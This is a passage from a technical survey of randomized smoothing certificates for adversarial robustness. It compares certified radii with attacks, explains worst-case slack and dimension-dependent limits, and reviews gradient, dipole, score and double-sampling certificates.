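The distance between the computed radius and the shortest attack found has four parts. The first is sampling error, the radius lost by using a cautious lower bound instead of the true p. The second is the radius lost by setting p_B to 1 − p_A. The third is worst-case slack, the remaining distance to the true radius. The fourth is the distance from the true radius to the attack, which is due to the attack's weakness.

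In the earlier example, σ = 0.5, the top class has probability 0.9 and the runner-up has probability 0.05. Suppose that the classifier assigned 900 of 1,000 noisy copies to the top class, and that the shortest attack found has length 1.2.

| Quantity | ℓ2 length | What separates it from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Computed radius | 0.56 | – |
| Radius from the true p_A | 0.64 | Sampling error, 0.08 |
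| Radius from the true p_A and p_B | 0.73 | Shortcut, 0.09 |
| True radius | unknown | Worst-case slack |
| Shortest attack found | 1.20 | Attack weakness |

Slack and attack weakness add up to 0.47 here, and nothing in these numbers tells how much belongs to each.

The certifier can estimate the sampling error by putting the observed share of votes into the formula in place of its lower bound. Cohen and colleagues did something similar when they kept the vote shares fixed and recalculated the certified accuracy for larger and smaller numbers of copies. In the example, 100,000 copies would remove most of the sampling error, but *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with that many copies would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. The estimate of sampling error fails when every copy returns the same class, because the observed share is then 1 and the formula gives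 an infinite radius. A careful report counts these images separately, since any amount of their gap could be due to sampling error.

Measuring the loss from the shortcut requires no further runs of the model. The certifier counts the runner-up's votes in the same sample and computes an upper bound on its probability, splitting α between this bound and the lower bound on the top class. It then compares the resulting two-class radius with the simpler one. Cullen and colleagues used the two-class radius throughout, so their ratios include sampling error, slack and attack weakness but no loss from the shortcut.

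Separating slack from attack weakness takes a tighter certificate or a stronger attack. Lee and colleagues' exhaustive search eliminates attack weakness, so the 15.2 points that their certificate missed at two pixels consist of sampling error, the shortcut and slack. Sampling error is probably a small part, because they used 100,000 noisy copies per image. Their comparison of two proofs isolates slack completely, because both proofs start from the same p, estimated from the same votes. Running the base classifier at a second noise level can also reveal slack without an attack, by ruling out the worst-case classifier.

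A linear base classifier can be used to test the attack, because its true radius equals the certified radius computed from the exact p. Any gap between that radius and the smallest successful perturbation the attack finds is therefore due to weakness in the attack. An attack that does badly on this test can be discarded, but doing well proves little about how it will perform on neural networks, which are much harder to attack through noise.

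### Mistakes that distort the measurement

The most basic mistake is to attack the base classifier and report the result as if it applied to the smoothed one. A perturbation can change the base classifier's answer on the noise-free image while most noisy copies of the perturbed image still receive the original label. For one ImageNet image, Maho and colleagues found the nearest perturbation that changed the base network's answer, then continued in the same direction. The smoothed prediction changed only after a further distance of about 4. The length of the first perturbation would have been far too low an upper limit on the smoothed classifier's radius, and might even have seemed to contradict a valid certificate.

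Attacks on the base classifier can still supply starting points, as long as the attacker then confirms that the smoothed classifier's prediction has changed.

The number of noisy copies affects both the attack and the final vote. During the attack, too few copies give a poor gradient and a longer perturbation than necessary, which makes the gap look larger. During the vote on the attacked image, too few copies make the classifier abstain often. Salman and colleagues counted abstentions as errors, and the accuracy they measured under attack rose as the classifier used more copies and abstained less. With few copies, an evaluator who does the same may count the attack as successful on images whose smoothed prediction never changed, and so get an upper limit that is too low. An evaluator can avoid this by requiring a clear win for another class, as Cullen and colleagues did. The final vote should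 also use fresh noise, because the attack may have exploited peculiarities of the noise it used.

A failed attack gives no upper limit and doesn't prove robustness. On ImageNet with σ = 1, Cullen and colleagues' certificate-guided attack succeeded on 52 percent of images and PGD on 91 percent. So on at least 39 percent of the images, PGD succeeded and the certificate-guided attack failed, even though the certificate-guided attack usually found the shortest perturbations. Someone who had run only that attack might have mistaken all of these images for robust ones. Running several attacks and keeping the shortest successful perturbation for each image avoids much of this error.

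Attacks on graphs show the same problem in discrete data. A graph neural network labels the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations, and an attacker adds or removes links. Gradient attacks handle this poorly because a gradient measures the effect of small continuous changes, while a link is either present or absent. Changing two links together can also have the opposite effect to changing each alone. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi et al., 2025) instead uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most damaging sets of changes, combines them and mutates them at random. On a citation network with up to ten changed links per node, the best earlier gradient attack failed to alter the labels of 16 nodes, while the genetic algorithm failed on two. The gradient attack did better when only one changed link was allowed, so neither method can safely replace the other.

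These attacks targeted ordinary, unsmoothed models, but Akhondzadeh and colleagues also used the search against a smoothed one. Because the search needs no gradients, they could use it to directly reduce the share of nodes with a certificate. By changing up to 5 percent of the links, they reduced certified accuracy below that of a simple model that ignores links, while the smoothed model's ordinary accuracy stayed the same. The altered links had lowered p on many nodes without pushing it below one half. Low certified accuracy on data from an untrusted source may therefore reflect tampering as well as a loose proof, so the gap should be measured on clean inputs.

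Finally, the certificate and the attack have to measure the size of a change in the same way. Many attacks limit the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single number in the input, whereas Gaussian certificates limit the ℓ2 norm. In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) present a defense that narrows the gap between ℓ2 certificates and empirical robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. Both figures can be useful, but they are not limits on the same radius, so their difference doesn't measure what the certificate misses. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) has the same mismatch and warns that its ℓ2 certificate is not a full guarantee against its ℓ∞ attacker.

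An ℓ2 certificate can be converted to an ℓ∞ certificate, but the resulting radius is much smaller. If an image consists of d numbers, an ℓ2 certificate of radius r also covers every perturbation whose ℓ∞ size is at most r/√d. On CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, Salman and colleagues needed an ℓ2 radius of 0.435 to cover changes of just 2 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. For a successful attack, it is simpler to measure the perturbation's ℓ2 length, which is a valid upper limit on the ℓ2 radius whatever norm the attacker used to find the perturbation.

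## Why one probability says too little

Worst-case slack arises because p depends only on the base classifier's outputs where noise around the clean input lands, and a perturbation moves that noise elsewhere. Suppose the input is the number 0, σ is 1, and the base classifier returns class A everywhere except between 3 and 4, where it returns B. Noise lands in that interval with probability 0.0013, so p is 0.9987 and the general certificate gives a radius of 3.0.

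In fact, no perturbation changes the prediction, so the true radius is infinite. The input most favorable to B is 3.5, the middle of the interval. Even there, the noisy input lands inside the interval with probability only 0.383, so the smoothed model still predicts A.

The worst-case classifier with the same p returns B for every number above 3.007. It is almost impossible to distinguish from the actual classifier by sampling noise around the input 0. The two differ mainly above 4, where noise around 0 lands about three times in 100,000 but noise around 3.5 lands 31 percent of the time. The table compares the probability of A that the certificate guarantees with the actual probability.

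| Perturbed input | Guaranteed probability of A | Actual probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.843 | 0.864 |
| 3 | 0.503 | 0.659 |
| 3.5 | 0.311 | 0.617 |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.864 |
| 8 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

The certificate is this conservative for good reason. If the interval ran from 3 to 4.4 instead, p would fall by less than 0.00003, or about three noisy copies in 100,000, but the smoothed prediction would change at 3.43. No realistic sample of noise around 0 can distinguish a classifier with a true radius of 3.43 from one whose smoothed prediction no attack can change.

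The example carries over to images if B fills the space between two parallel planes. Cohen and colleagues thought that analyzing a large network's decision boundaries in detail would take too much computation. Smoothing avoids this analysis, which is why the certificate has slack.

### The crescent outside the ball

Ettedgui and colleagues define an underestimation function that gives the slack as a probability for a given base classifier, input, noise distribution and perturbation size ε.

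The main theorem uses noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r around the input, because probabilities are then shares of the ball's volume. Perturbing the input moves the ball. The old and new balls overlap, but the ball loses a crescent on one side and gains one of equal volume on the other. L denotes the share of the ball's volume in each crescent.

Since p depends only on the old ball, it contains no information about the gained crescent. As with uniform noise on each coordinate, the worst-case classifier returns the winning class c throughout the lost crescent and nowhere in the gained one, so the guaranteed probability is p − L. If the actual base classifier returns c in part of the gained crescent, the true probability is higher than p − L.

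Suppose the base classifier returns c everywhere except inside a cone with its tip at the input and an angle θ between its axis and its side. Ettedgui and colleagues prove that the most damaging perturbation moves the ball straight along the axis, into the cone. The lost crescent then lies entirely in class c, as in the worst case, so the gap is the volume of the gained crescent outside the cone divided by the ball's volume.

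The cone covers the whole gained crescent and leaves no gap once θ reaches arccos(ε/2r), which is 87 degrees for a perturbation one tenth as long as the ball's radius. As the cone narrows below that angle, it covers less of the crescent and the gap grows continuously. A narrower cone has a more sharply bent boundary, so Ettedgui and colleagues conclude that certificates based on p miss more where the boundary is more curved. They prove the same for a wedge formed by two flat pieces, which is closer to the case of neural networks because many common ones have boundaries made of flat pieces.

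In the limit of an infinitely thin cone, the gap equals L. In d dimensions,

L = 1 − I((d + 1)/2, 1/2),

where I is the regularized incomplete beta function evaluated at 1 − (ε/2r)². This tends to 1 as d grows with ε and r fixed. For a perturbation one tenth as long as the ball's radius, L is 7 percent in three dimensions, 38 percent in 100, and 84 percent in 784, the size of an MNIST digit. In 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, it is 99.4 percent. The two balls then have almost no volume in common, and the certificate guarantees almost nothing.

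### What the cone theorem leaves open

The theorem proves that the gap can be close to 1, but the extreme case is odd. An infinitely thin cone has no volume, so the base classifier returns c everywhere and p = 1. The certificate can't establish from p that the classifier is constant, because uniform noise never leaves its ball. Gaussian noise reaches everywhere, so an exact p of 1 would prove that the classifier is constant, and the gap would be zero.

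The effect of dimension also depends on keeping r fixed. Along any one direction, noise from the ball has a standard deviation of about r/√d, so the noise on each pixel shrinks as the image grows. In 3,072 dimensions, a perturbation of length r/10 is 5.5 standard deviations long. If r instead grows in proportion to √d, the noise per pixel stays constant and L approaches a value that depends only on the ratio of the perturbation's length to that noise.

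The gap between the true probability and the guaranteed one is smaller for cones that give a realistic p. In 3,072 dimensions, a cone with θ = 80 degrees fills less than one part in 10²⁰ of the ball. For p to be 0.9, θ must be 88.7 degrees. A perturbation of one standard deviation along the axis then leaves c with a probability of 0.61, while the certificate for uniform noise guarantees 0.52. With Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation, both probabilities are about 0.61, so the gap almost disappears.

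In high dimensions, nearly all noisy copies lie at about the same distance from the input, so the side of the cone cuts through them almost exactly as a flat boundary would. The Gaussian certificate is exact for flat boundaries, so the gap of 0.09 in this example comes from the uniform noise, not the curvature. A Gaussian certificate can still have a lot of slack in high dimensions, as the two parallel planes show, but the cone theorem doesn't measure how much it has for a trained network.

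### A test that needs no attack

Ettedgui and colleagues also propose a way to detect slack in a real network's certificate. The certifier draws noise uniformly from balls of increasing radius around the input and records how often the base classifier returns c. One worst-case classifier for the ball of radius r returns c only inside that ball, so it returns c less often in any larger ball. If the measured probability rises, the base classifier cannot be that worst-case classifier, and Ettedgui and colleagues conclude that the certificate is below the exact value.

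They ran the test on CIFAR-10 with networks from *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020). Nearly half of the correctly classified images passed, which means the certificate was not optimal for those images.

The conclusion needs a qualification, because there is more than one worst-case classifier. Points outside both the old and the new ball affect neither p nor the probability after the attack, so a worst-case classifier can return c there too. For example, a base classifier that returns another class only in the gained crescent has a gap of zero, but as the ball grows, its probability of c falls and then rises again once the ball contains most of the crescent.

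A rise in the probability of c that starts right at r is conclusive for any perturbation the general certificate covers. If the gap were zero, the other class would have to fill the entire gained crescent. The crescent's share of the thin shell just outside the ball is larger than the other class's share of the ball, so the probability of c would fall at first.

The test also doesn't measure the size of the gap, and a falling probability doesn't show whether there is one. For example, a flat boundary some distance from the input gives a falling probability, even though the certificate for uniform noise has slack there. The figure of nearly half is for uniform noise and can't be applied to Gaussian certificates. Anyone who repeats the test needs enough noisy copies to distinguish a real rise from sampling error, especially where both probabilities are close to 1.

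### How the limits grow with dimension

Several papers from 2020 and 2021 prove that certified radii become small, or the required noise becomes large, when the input has many dimensions. Most of them cover a family of norms, the ℓs norms. The ℓs norm of a perturbation is the s-th root of the sum of its absolute changes, each raised to the power s. As s grows, the norm approaches the largest absolute change, which is the ℓ∞ norm.

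*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) gives a lower bound on the noise needed to protect every base classifier whose top class leads the runner-up by some fixed margin. The noise distributions around the clean input and any allowed perturbed input must overlap heavily, because otherwise a base classifier could tell them apart and break the guarantee. For s above 2, an ℓs ball of radius ε in d dimensions contains perturbations of ℓ2 length ε · d^(1/2 − 1/s) in many perpendicular directions. Masking all of them requires the noise variance in at least 99 percent of the pixels to grow at least in proportion to d^(1 − 2/s).

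For the ℓ∞ norm, the variance grows in proportion to d. Suppose the attacker may change every color value by up to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, and the guarantee has to hold whenever the top class leads by more than 0.5. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the theorem then requires noise of at least 155 steps per color value. Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation of about 4,600 steps, which would leave nothing in the photograph that a network could recognize.

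*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) bounds the radius directly for a large class of distributions that add independent noise from the same distribution to every coordinate. Yang and colleagues allow any noise, even a different distribution at every input, but impose two conditions. First, every base classifier whose p exceeds one half by a fixed margin must be safe up to the stated radius. Second, for any two inputs at least 1 apart, some base classifier must be able to tell them apart despite the noise. Together, these conditions limit the radius, and Gaussian noise reaches the limit up to a constant factor.

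Hayes (2020), in *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees*, studied one certification method, which bounds the change in the class probabilities through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. Its certified radius shrinks toward zero as s grows, and for even s the formula for the radius implies the same dependence on dimension as in the work of Kumar and colleagues.

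The fifth result concerns the ℓ2 norm, where Gaussian smoothing had seemed safe. Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, consider all continuous noise distributions that are symmetric about the origin. In the notation of *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), their bound is

R < (5/√d) Ψ⁻¹(p / (1 − 5·10⁻⁷)),

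where Ψ⁻¹(u) is the radius of the ball around the origin that contains a share u of the noise.

| Result | Noise covered | What the theorem limits | Dependence on dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blum and colleagues | Any | Variance per pixel needed to protect every base classifier, s > 2 | At least d^(1 − 2/s) |
| Kumar and colleagues | Independent and identical in each coordinate | Certified ℓs radius, s > 2 | At most d^(1/s − 1/2) |
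| Yang and colleagues | Any, may vary with the input | Certified ℓs radius | At most the smaller of 1 and d^(1/s − 1/2) |
| Hayes | Generalized Gaussian | ℓs radius from one method | d^(1/s − 1/2) for even s |
| Wu and colleagues | Continuous and symmetric | Certified ℓ2 radius | 1/√d, multiplied by the length of the noise |

The bound in the last row is less restrictive than it looks, because Gaussian noise in d dimensions has a length of about σ√d. This √d cancels the one in the bound, which leaves about 5σ for images of every size. At σ = 0.5 the bound is 2.5, above the limit of 1.9 that 100,000 noisy copies impose. The bound shrinks with dimension only if the total length of the noise stays fixed. This fits a remark by Wu and colleagues that training on noisy images eases some of the limitations in practice, since such training lets the base classifier cope with longer noise.

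For the ℓ∞ norm, the certified radius does shrink as the input dimension d grows. The usual conversion divides an ℓ2 radius by √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for the larger photograph. Blum and colleagues show that no noise can do much better for all base classifiers.

### Whether smoothing itself has these limits

Ettedgui and colleagues argue that the limits come from how people certify smoothed classifiers, not from smoothing itself. The theorems support this view. Blum and colleagues require protection "for all base classifiers". Kumar and colleagues define the radius as one that holds for every classifier with the given probabilities of the top two classes, and prove their bound with a linear classifier. Wu and colleagues construct an artificial classifier with the same p as the actual one, and a short perturbation that brings the artificial classifier's probability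 below one half. This limits any certificate that must also hold for the artificial classifier, but it doesn't provide an attack on the actual one.

Yang and colleagues limit their conclusion to techniques that use only the probability of classifying a noisy input correctly. They name additional information about the base classifier as one way around the barrier. Certificates that use more than two classes might be another, since the proof covers the two-class case and they don't know whether a similarly strong barrier exists for more classes. Hayes's result is narrower still because it limits one method, and a different proof using the same probabilities could give a larger radius.

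Wu and colleagues report that on real data, certified radii come close to their upper bounds. This leaves little room for better certificates that use only p, but the true radii could still be much larger than the certified ones.

A simple classifier shows that smoothing itself does not impose this limit. Suppose the base classifier calls a photograph "bright" if its average color value is above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the photograph's average is 0.8. Smoothing with Gaussian noise leaves this rule unchanged. An attacker has to lower the average by 0.3, so the true ℓ∞ radius is 0.3, or 76 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, regardless of the number of pixels. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, the certified ℓ2 radius is at most 1.9, which converts to an ℓ∞ radius of about one step for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

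The loss here comes from sampling. The classifier is linear, so an exact p would give the full radius, but p is too close to 1 to be distinguished from 1 by sampling. The theorems don't apply to this classifier because they concern values of p at a fixed distance below 1, and its p approaches 1 as the image grows.

Li and colleagues give a more general argument. They assume that the base classifier returns the correct class on all noisy copies whose noise is up to a certain length, except on a set of probability zero. They then prove that adding the class probability under a second noise distribution raises the certified ℓ2 radius to at least 0.02σ√d once d is large enough, while p alone gives a radius that doesn't grow with d. Both certificates are for the same smoothed classifier, so the difference is due entirely to the certificates. However, the assumption is strong, and sampling can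 make it plausible but never confirm it. Their noise is also much more concentrated near the input than ordinary Gaussian noise.

Although the theorems do not limit smoothing, trained networks are not necessarily robust far beyond the radii that have been proved. Hayes attacked smoothed classifiers on 400 CIFAR-10 images and found successful perturbations about 2 to 2.5 times as long as the certified radii, which were smaller than the best radii that p allows. The stronger attacks by Cullen and colleagues typically succeeded at 1.56 times the certified radius on CIFAR-10 and at 2.3 to 2.6 times on ImageNet.

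If true radii grew in proportion to √d, an ImageNet photograph's radius would be seven times that of a CIFAR-10 image, because the photograph has 49 times as many numbers. Li and colleagues note that certified ℓ2 radii are similar across datasets of different sizes. If so, the ratios above imply that the true radii of the successfully attacked ImageNet photographs can typically be only about 2.6 times those of CIFAR-10 images. Even an exact certificate for these networks would then fall well short of the sevenfold increase.

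## Measuring more about the classifier: gradients, scores and extra noise

The certifier estimates p by counting the noisy copies that return the winning class c, and it ignores everything else about them. The same queries show in which directions the wrong answers lie, and further queries can test inputs that the smoothing noise rarely reaches. Any of these measurements may rule out the current worst-case classifier, and none requires the network's weights.

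The Neyman–Pearson lemma handles only one measured probability. Chernoff and Scheffé published a version for any number of measurements in 1952, and Mohapatra and colleagues use it to certify smoothed classifiers. Write h(z) for the probability that a classifier h returns c on the noisy copy z, n(z) for the likelihood of z under noise around x, and n_δ(z) for its likelihood under noise around x + δ. Each measurement is a weighted total

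m_i = ∫ w_i(z) h(z) dz

with a known weight function w_i. For p, the weight is n(z). Let h* be the classifier that returns c exactly where

n_δ(z) < k₁w₁(z) + … + k_m w_m(z).

If the numbers k₁, …, k_m make h* reproduce every measured value, then no other classifier with those values gives c a lower probability at x + δ.

To prove this, note that for any h, the product of h(z) − h*(z) and n_δ(z) − k₁w₁(z) − … − k_m w_m(z) is never negative, because h* is 1, the largest value h can take, where the second factor is negative, and 0, the smallest, where it is positive. Integrating the product over all z shows that the probability of c at x + δ under h is at least the probability under h* plus the sum of the terms k_i(m_i(h) − m_i(h*)), which are zero when the measurements agree.

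Those terms also determine how to treat sampling error. The certifier can safely use a lower confidence bound on m_i if the multiplier k_i is positive, and an upper bound if k_i is negative. When p is the only measurement, its multiplier is always positive, so a lower bound is enough. With several measurements, the certifier has to find the multipliers and check their signs.

### The gradient

The probability of c changes as the input moves, and its gradient gives the direction and rate of the steepest increase. Under Gaussian noise, the certifier can obtain this gradient from the votes themselves:

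gradient = E[ε · 1{f(x + ε) = c}] / σ².

The term 1{…} equals 1 when the base classifier returns c and 0 otherwise. The certifier therefore averages the noise vectors, counting those that led to another class as zero. If the noisy inputs assigned to other classes lie mostly on one side of the original input, the average points to the other side.

G is the length of the gradient, and φ(t) is the height of the standard normal curve at t. G is at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, and only a half-space classifier reaches this maximum. When only p is known, the worst-case classifier is a half-space, so a G below the maximum rules it out.

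Mohapatra and colleagues and Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, independently found what replaces it. The new worst-case classifier returns c in a slab between two parallel flat boundaries, both perpendicular to the gradient. Suppose that one boundary lies bσ ahead of the input in the direction of the attack and the other aσ behind it. The certified radius R then follows from three equations:

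Φ(a) + Φ(b) − 1 = p

φ(b) − φ(a) = σG

Φ(b − R/σ) + Φ(a + R/σ) − 1 = 1/2.

The first two make the slab fit the measurements, and the third gives the point where the probability of c falls to one half. If G is at its maximum, a is infinite and R equals the usual σΦ⁻¹(p).

For example, suppose the base classifier returns A on a slab extending 2σ to either side of the input. Then p = 0.9545, and the gradient is zero because the wrong answers on the two sides balance. Using p alone, the certified radius is 1.69σ. Using the gradient as well, a = b = 2 and the certified radius is 2.00σ, which is also the true radius.

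The certified radius falls as G rises, so a zero gradient gives the largest possible gain.

| p | Radius from p alone | Radius if the gradient is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.68σ |
| 0.8 | 0.84σ | 1.27σ |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 1.64σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.58σ |
| 0.999 | 3.09σ | 3.29σ |

The gain is never more than about 0.46σ. Levine and colleagues prove that the certificate is tight, so no proof can certify a larger radius from p and G alone, and they present this as a negative result. The gradient can be zero even when the wrong answers don't surround the input evenly, because half of them can lie directly ahead of the attacker and half directly behind, in what they call a "sandwich". The attacker then faces half as many wrong answers as before, which moves the boundary only a little farther away.

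The gradient is more useful against restricted attackers. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the certified region is convex and narrowest in the direction opposite to the gradient. An ℓ2 attacker can choose that direction, but an attacker who may change only the red values of an image usually cannot. Under the ℓ1 norm, the best attack on this region changes a single number, and that change is nearly perpendicular to a gradient spread over many pixels. When G is at its maximum, only a half-space fits the measurements, so the certificate covers the entire half-space, even though its ℓ2 radius is no larger than before.

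Their experiments on Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers are consistent with this. Certified accuracy rose only marginally for ℓ2 attacks, but much more for ℓ1 and red-channel attacks. The ℓ1 results were still below those of systems that smooth with uniform noise, though such systems do poorly against ℓ2 attacks.

### What it costs to measure a gradient

A gradient has one component for each number in the image. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that measuring all of them usefully would take 10 billion noisy copies for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet photograph. The ℓ2 certificate needs only the gradient's length, which takes fewer copies to measure. The researchers divide the copies into two batches, average the noise vectors in each, and take the dot product of the two averages. The random errors in the batches are independent, so they cancel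 on average, and the dot product estimates the squared length.

Even so, they used 200,000 copies per image on CIFAR-10 and 1,250,000 on ImageNet, because the usual 100,000 would have increased the radius only slightly. Suppose p is known to be 0.9 for an ImageNet photograph, where G could be at most 0.18/σ, and the dot product comes out as exactly zero. With 100,000 copies, their formula still gives an upper limit of 0.13/σ on G, which raises the radius from the 1.28σ given by p alone to 1.34σ. With 1,250,000 copies, the limit on G is 0.04/σ and the radius is 1.54σ.

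For ℓ∞ attacks, the certifier needs the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, and the number of copies again grows in proportion to image size. Mohapatra and colleagues tried 4 million copies per CIFAR-10 image and found a small improvement.

Levine and colleagues used a less efficient estimator and tested it on digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. Even at that size, the gains were not significant until they used 10 million copies. They therefore designed dipole smoothing, a measurement that needs less computation. The certifier queries the base classifier at both x + ε and x − ε. A perturbation toward one of these points leads away from the other, so two wrong answers on opposite sides cannot both help the attacker.

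Let s be the probability that both queries return c, and u = p − s the probability that only the first does. At distance R, the probability of c is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) − R/σ) + Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 + s)/2) − R/σ) − Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 − s)/2) − R/σ).

The number of samples needed to estimate s and u does not depend on the size of the image. The benefit depends on how often wrong answers come in opposite pairs. At p = 0.9, if the answer opposite every wrong answer is also wrong, the radius is 1.64σ, the same as for a zero gradient. If the base classifier has a flat boundary, no pair contains two wrong answers and the radius stays at 1.28σ. If wrong answers on opposite sides are independent, s is 0.81 and the radius is only 1.31σ.

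Dipole smoothing brought modest gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, mostly for images with small radii and especially with a million queries per image. Images with large radii sometimes lost up to about 1 percent, because the queries come in pairs and so provide half as many independent samples.

### The distribution of scores

Many base classifiers return a score between 0 and 1 for each class, but the certifier discards these scores and records only the top-scoring class. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between a limited-information setting, where the certifier has only class probabilities, and a full-information setting, where it uses the distribution of the base classifier's outputs under the noise.

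An f-divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another by averaging a convex function f of their likelihood ratio. For example, f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The certifier first computes how far a perturbation of length R can move the noise distribution, as measured by one or more f-divergences. It then treats every distribution within that limit as a possible attack, even if no perturbation produces it. This gives the attacker more options, so the bound is valid but may be too low. The advantage is that, for many kinds of noise, the certifier can find the minimum over this larger set by convex optimization.

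How much the certifier loses depends on the divergence. Under Gaussian noise, a perturbation of length R has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of R²/(2σ²). Using this divergence and p alone, the radius is

R = σ √(−log(4p(1 − p))),

which is 1.01σ at p = 0.9 instead of 1.28σ. Yang and colleagues explain that the loss disappears if the certifier uses every member of another family, the hockey-stick divergences. Each of these measures how much of the perturbed distribution exceeds a fixed multiple of the clean one. Using all of them is not feasible in practice, and Dvijotham and colleagues used them only for Gaussian noise because they are harder to estimate in general.

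The framework's main benefit in the limited-information setting is therefore its generality. Dvijotham and colleagues reported improvements in either computation time or certified robustness on several image tasks and one audio task. *CRFL* (2021) applies the same method to noise added to a model's parameters, to defend against backdoors that participants might plant in a jointly trained model.

A certifier that knows the full distribution of scores can bound the average score directly. Suppose the score of c is 0.6 on half of the noisy copies and 0.8 on the other half. If the certifier knows only that the average is 0.7, the worst-case classifier scores 1 on 70 percent of copies and 0 on the rest, and its average can fall to one half when the input moves by 0.52σ. The full distribution rules out this classifier because no observed score was below 0.6. After 100,000 copies, the certifier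 can be confident that at least 99.993 percent of all scores are 0.6 or more, and the radius rises to about 2.8σ.

*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports that, for smoothed models that average scores, the distribution of scores gives better guarantees than the average alone on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Li and colleagues point out that a classifier can often do as well by turning scores into votes. In the example, every noisy copy votes for c, and the ordinary certificate from 100,000 votes is 3.8σ. Voting produces a different smoothed classifier, but someone who only needs a label may prefer it. Score certificates are more useful when the output is a number, such as the position of an object in a photograph.

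### A second noise distribution

Two classifiers with the same p and the same gradient can have very different true radii. For example, suppose an input has 3,072 numbers, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and the base classifier returns c on every noisy copy within 56.6σ of the input and another class farther out. This ball contains 95.45 percent of the noise, so p is 0.9545, and the gradient is zero by symmetry. Both values match those of the slab, so the gradient certificate is again 2.00σ, but the true radius is 11.6σ. Nearly all of the noise is perpendicular to any given perturbation, so moving the input by 11.6σ increases the distance from the original input to a typical noisy copy only from 55.4σ to 56.6σ.

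Li and colleagues distinguish such cases by measuring the probability of c under a second noise distribution. Call this probability p₂. Their method, Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing, solves

minimize Pr[h(x + δ + ε) = c]

subject to Pr[h(x + ε) = c] = p and Pr[h(x + ε₂) = c] = p₂,

where ε is the original noise and ε₂ the second. The generalized lemma gives the form of the worst-case classifier, with one multiplier for each probability. Li and colleagues prove that solving for the two multipliers gives the true minimum, so the certificate is the best possible from p and p₂.

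Two multipliers are easy to find for the noise used on ImageNet, where the second distribution is the original one with noise vectors longer than a chosen length T removed. Together, p and p₂ determine how often the base classifier returns c within distance T of the input and how often it does so farther away. The worst-case classifier assigns c within each region separately, again in order of likelihood ratio, and a binary search finds the threshold for each region.

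In the ball example, suppose T keeps the shorter half of the noise vectors. The classifier returns c on all of these copies, so p₂ = 1 and every wrong answer must lie in the outer half. The slab violates this condition, so the certified radius rises from 2.00σ to about 2.8σ.

Sampling gives an interval for each probability, and the worst combination is not always the two lower ends. For example, if p₂ falls while p stays fixed, some answers of c have to move from inside T to outside, which may make the attack harder. Li and colleagues prove that the minimum is a convex function of p and p₂, which lets them find the worst pair on the edge of the rectangle formed by the two intervals without testing every pair inside it.

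Their theorem that the certified radius grows as √d depends on the original noise as well as the second measurement. With ordinary Gaussian noise, no certification method could prove such growth from their assumption that the base classifier is always correct for noise up to some length, because the ball classifier satisfies that assumption and its true radius grows only as the fourth root of d. For an ImageNet photograph, that radius is 30.5σ, 2.6 times the CIFAR-10 value, while √d is seven times as large.

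The growth is this slow because the length of Gaussian noise hardly varies. For an ImageNet photograph, the squared length has a standard deviation of about 0.4 percent of its mean, so a moderate perturbation pushes most noisy copies out of the ball at once. Li and colleagues instead use a generalized Gaussian whose density is proportional to

‖ε‖^(−2k) exp(−‖ε‖²/(2σ′²)),

with k just below d/2 and σ′ chosen to keep the average squared length the same. On ImageNet they set k to d/2 − 4, which raises the standard deviation to 50 percent of the mean. A perturbation of length 0.02σ√d, the radius in the theorem, increases the average squared length by only 0.04 percent, so few copies leave the ball. That radius is 7.8σ for an ImageNet photograph but just 1.1σ for a CIFAR-10 image, less than ordinary Gaussian smoothing certifies at p = 0.9.

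Li and colleagues tested whether real networks fit the assumption, using 89 ImageNet images that a network trained with ordinary Gaussian noise classified correctly. They added random perturbations of increasing length, 1,000 at each length. For most images, the network was almost always right up to some length and almost always wrong beyond it, much like the ball classifier.

The measured gains are smaller than this might suggest. The table shows certified accuracy for networks trained on noisy images, measured on 1,000 test images per dataset with the best of three values of σ at each radius.

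| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | p alone | p and p₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.0 | 88.4% | 89.8% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 18.9% | 20.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 4.1% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 33.2% | 35.3% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 13.7% | 18.7% |

At σ = 1, the average certified radius rose by 5 percent on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and by 11 percent on ImageNet. Both certificates used 100,000 noisy copies per image, so these gains already account for dividing the copies between two measurements. The improvement is clearer than the one from using the gradient on ImageNet with twelve times as many copies.

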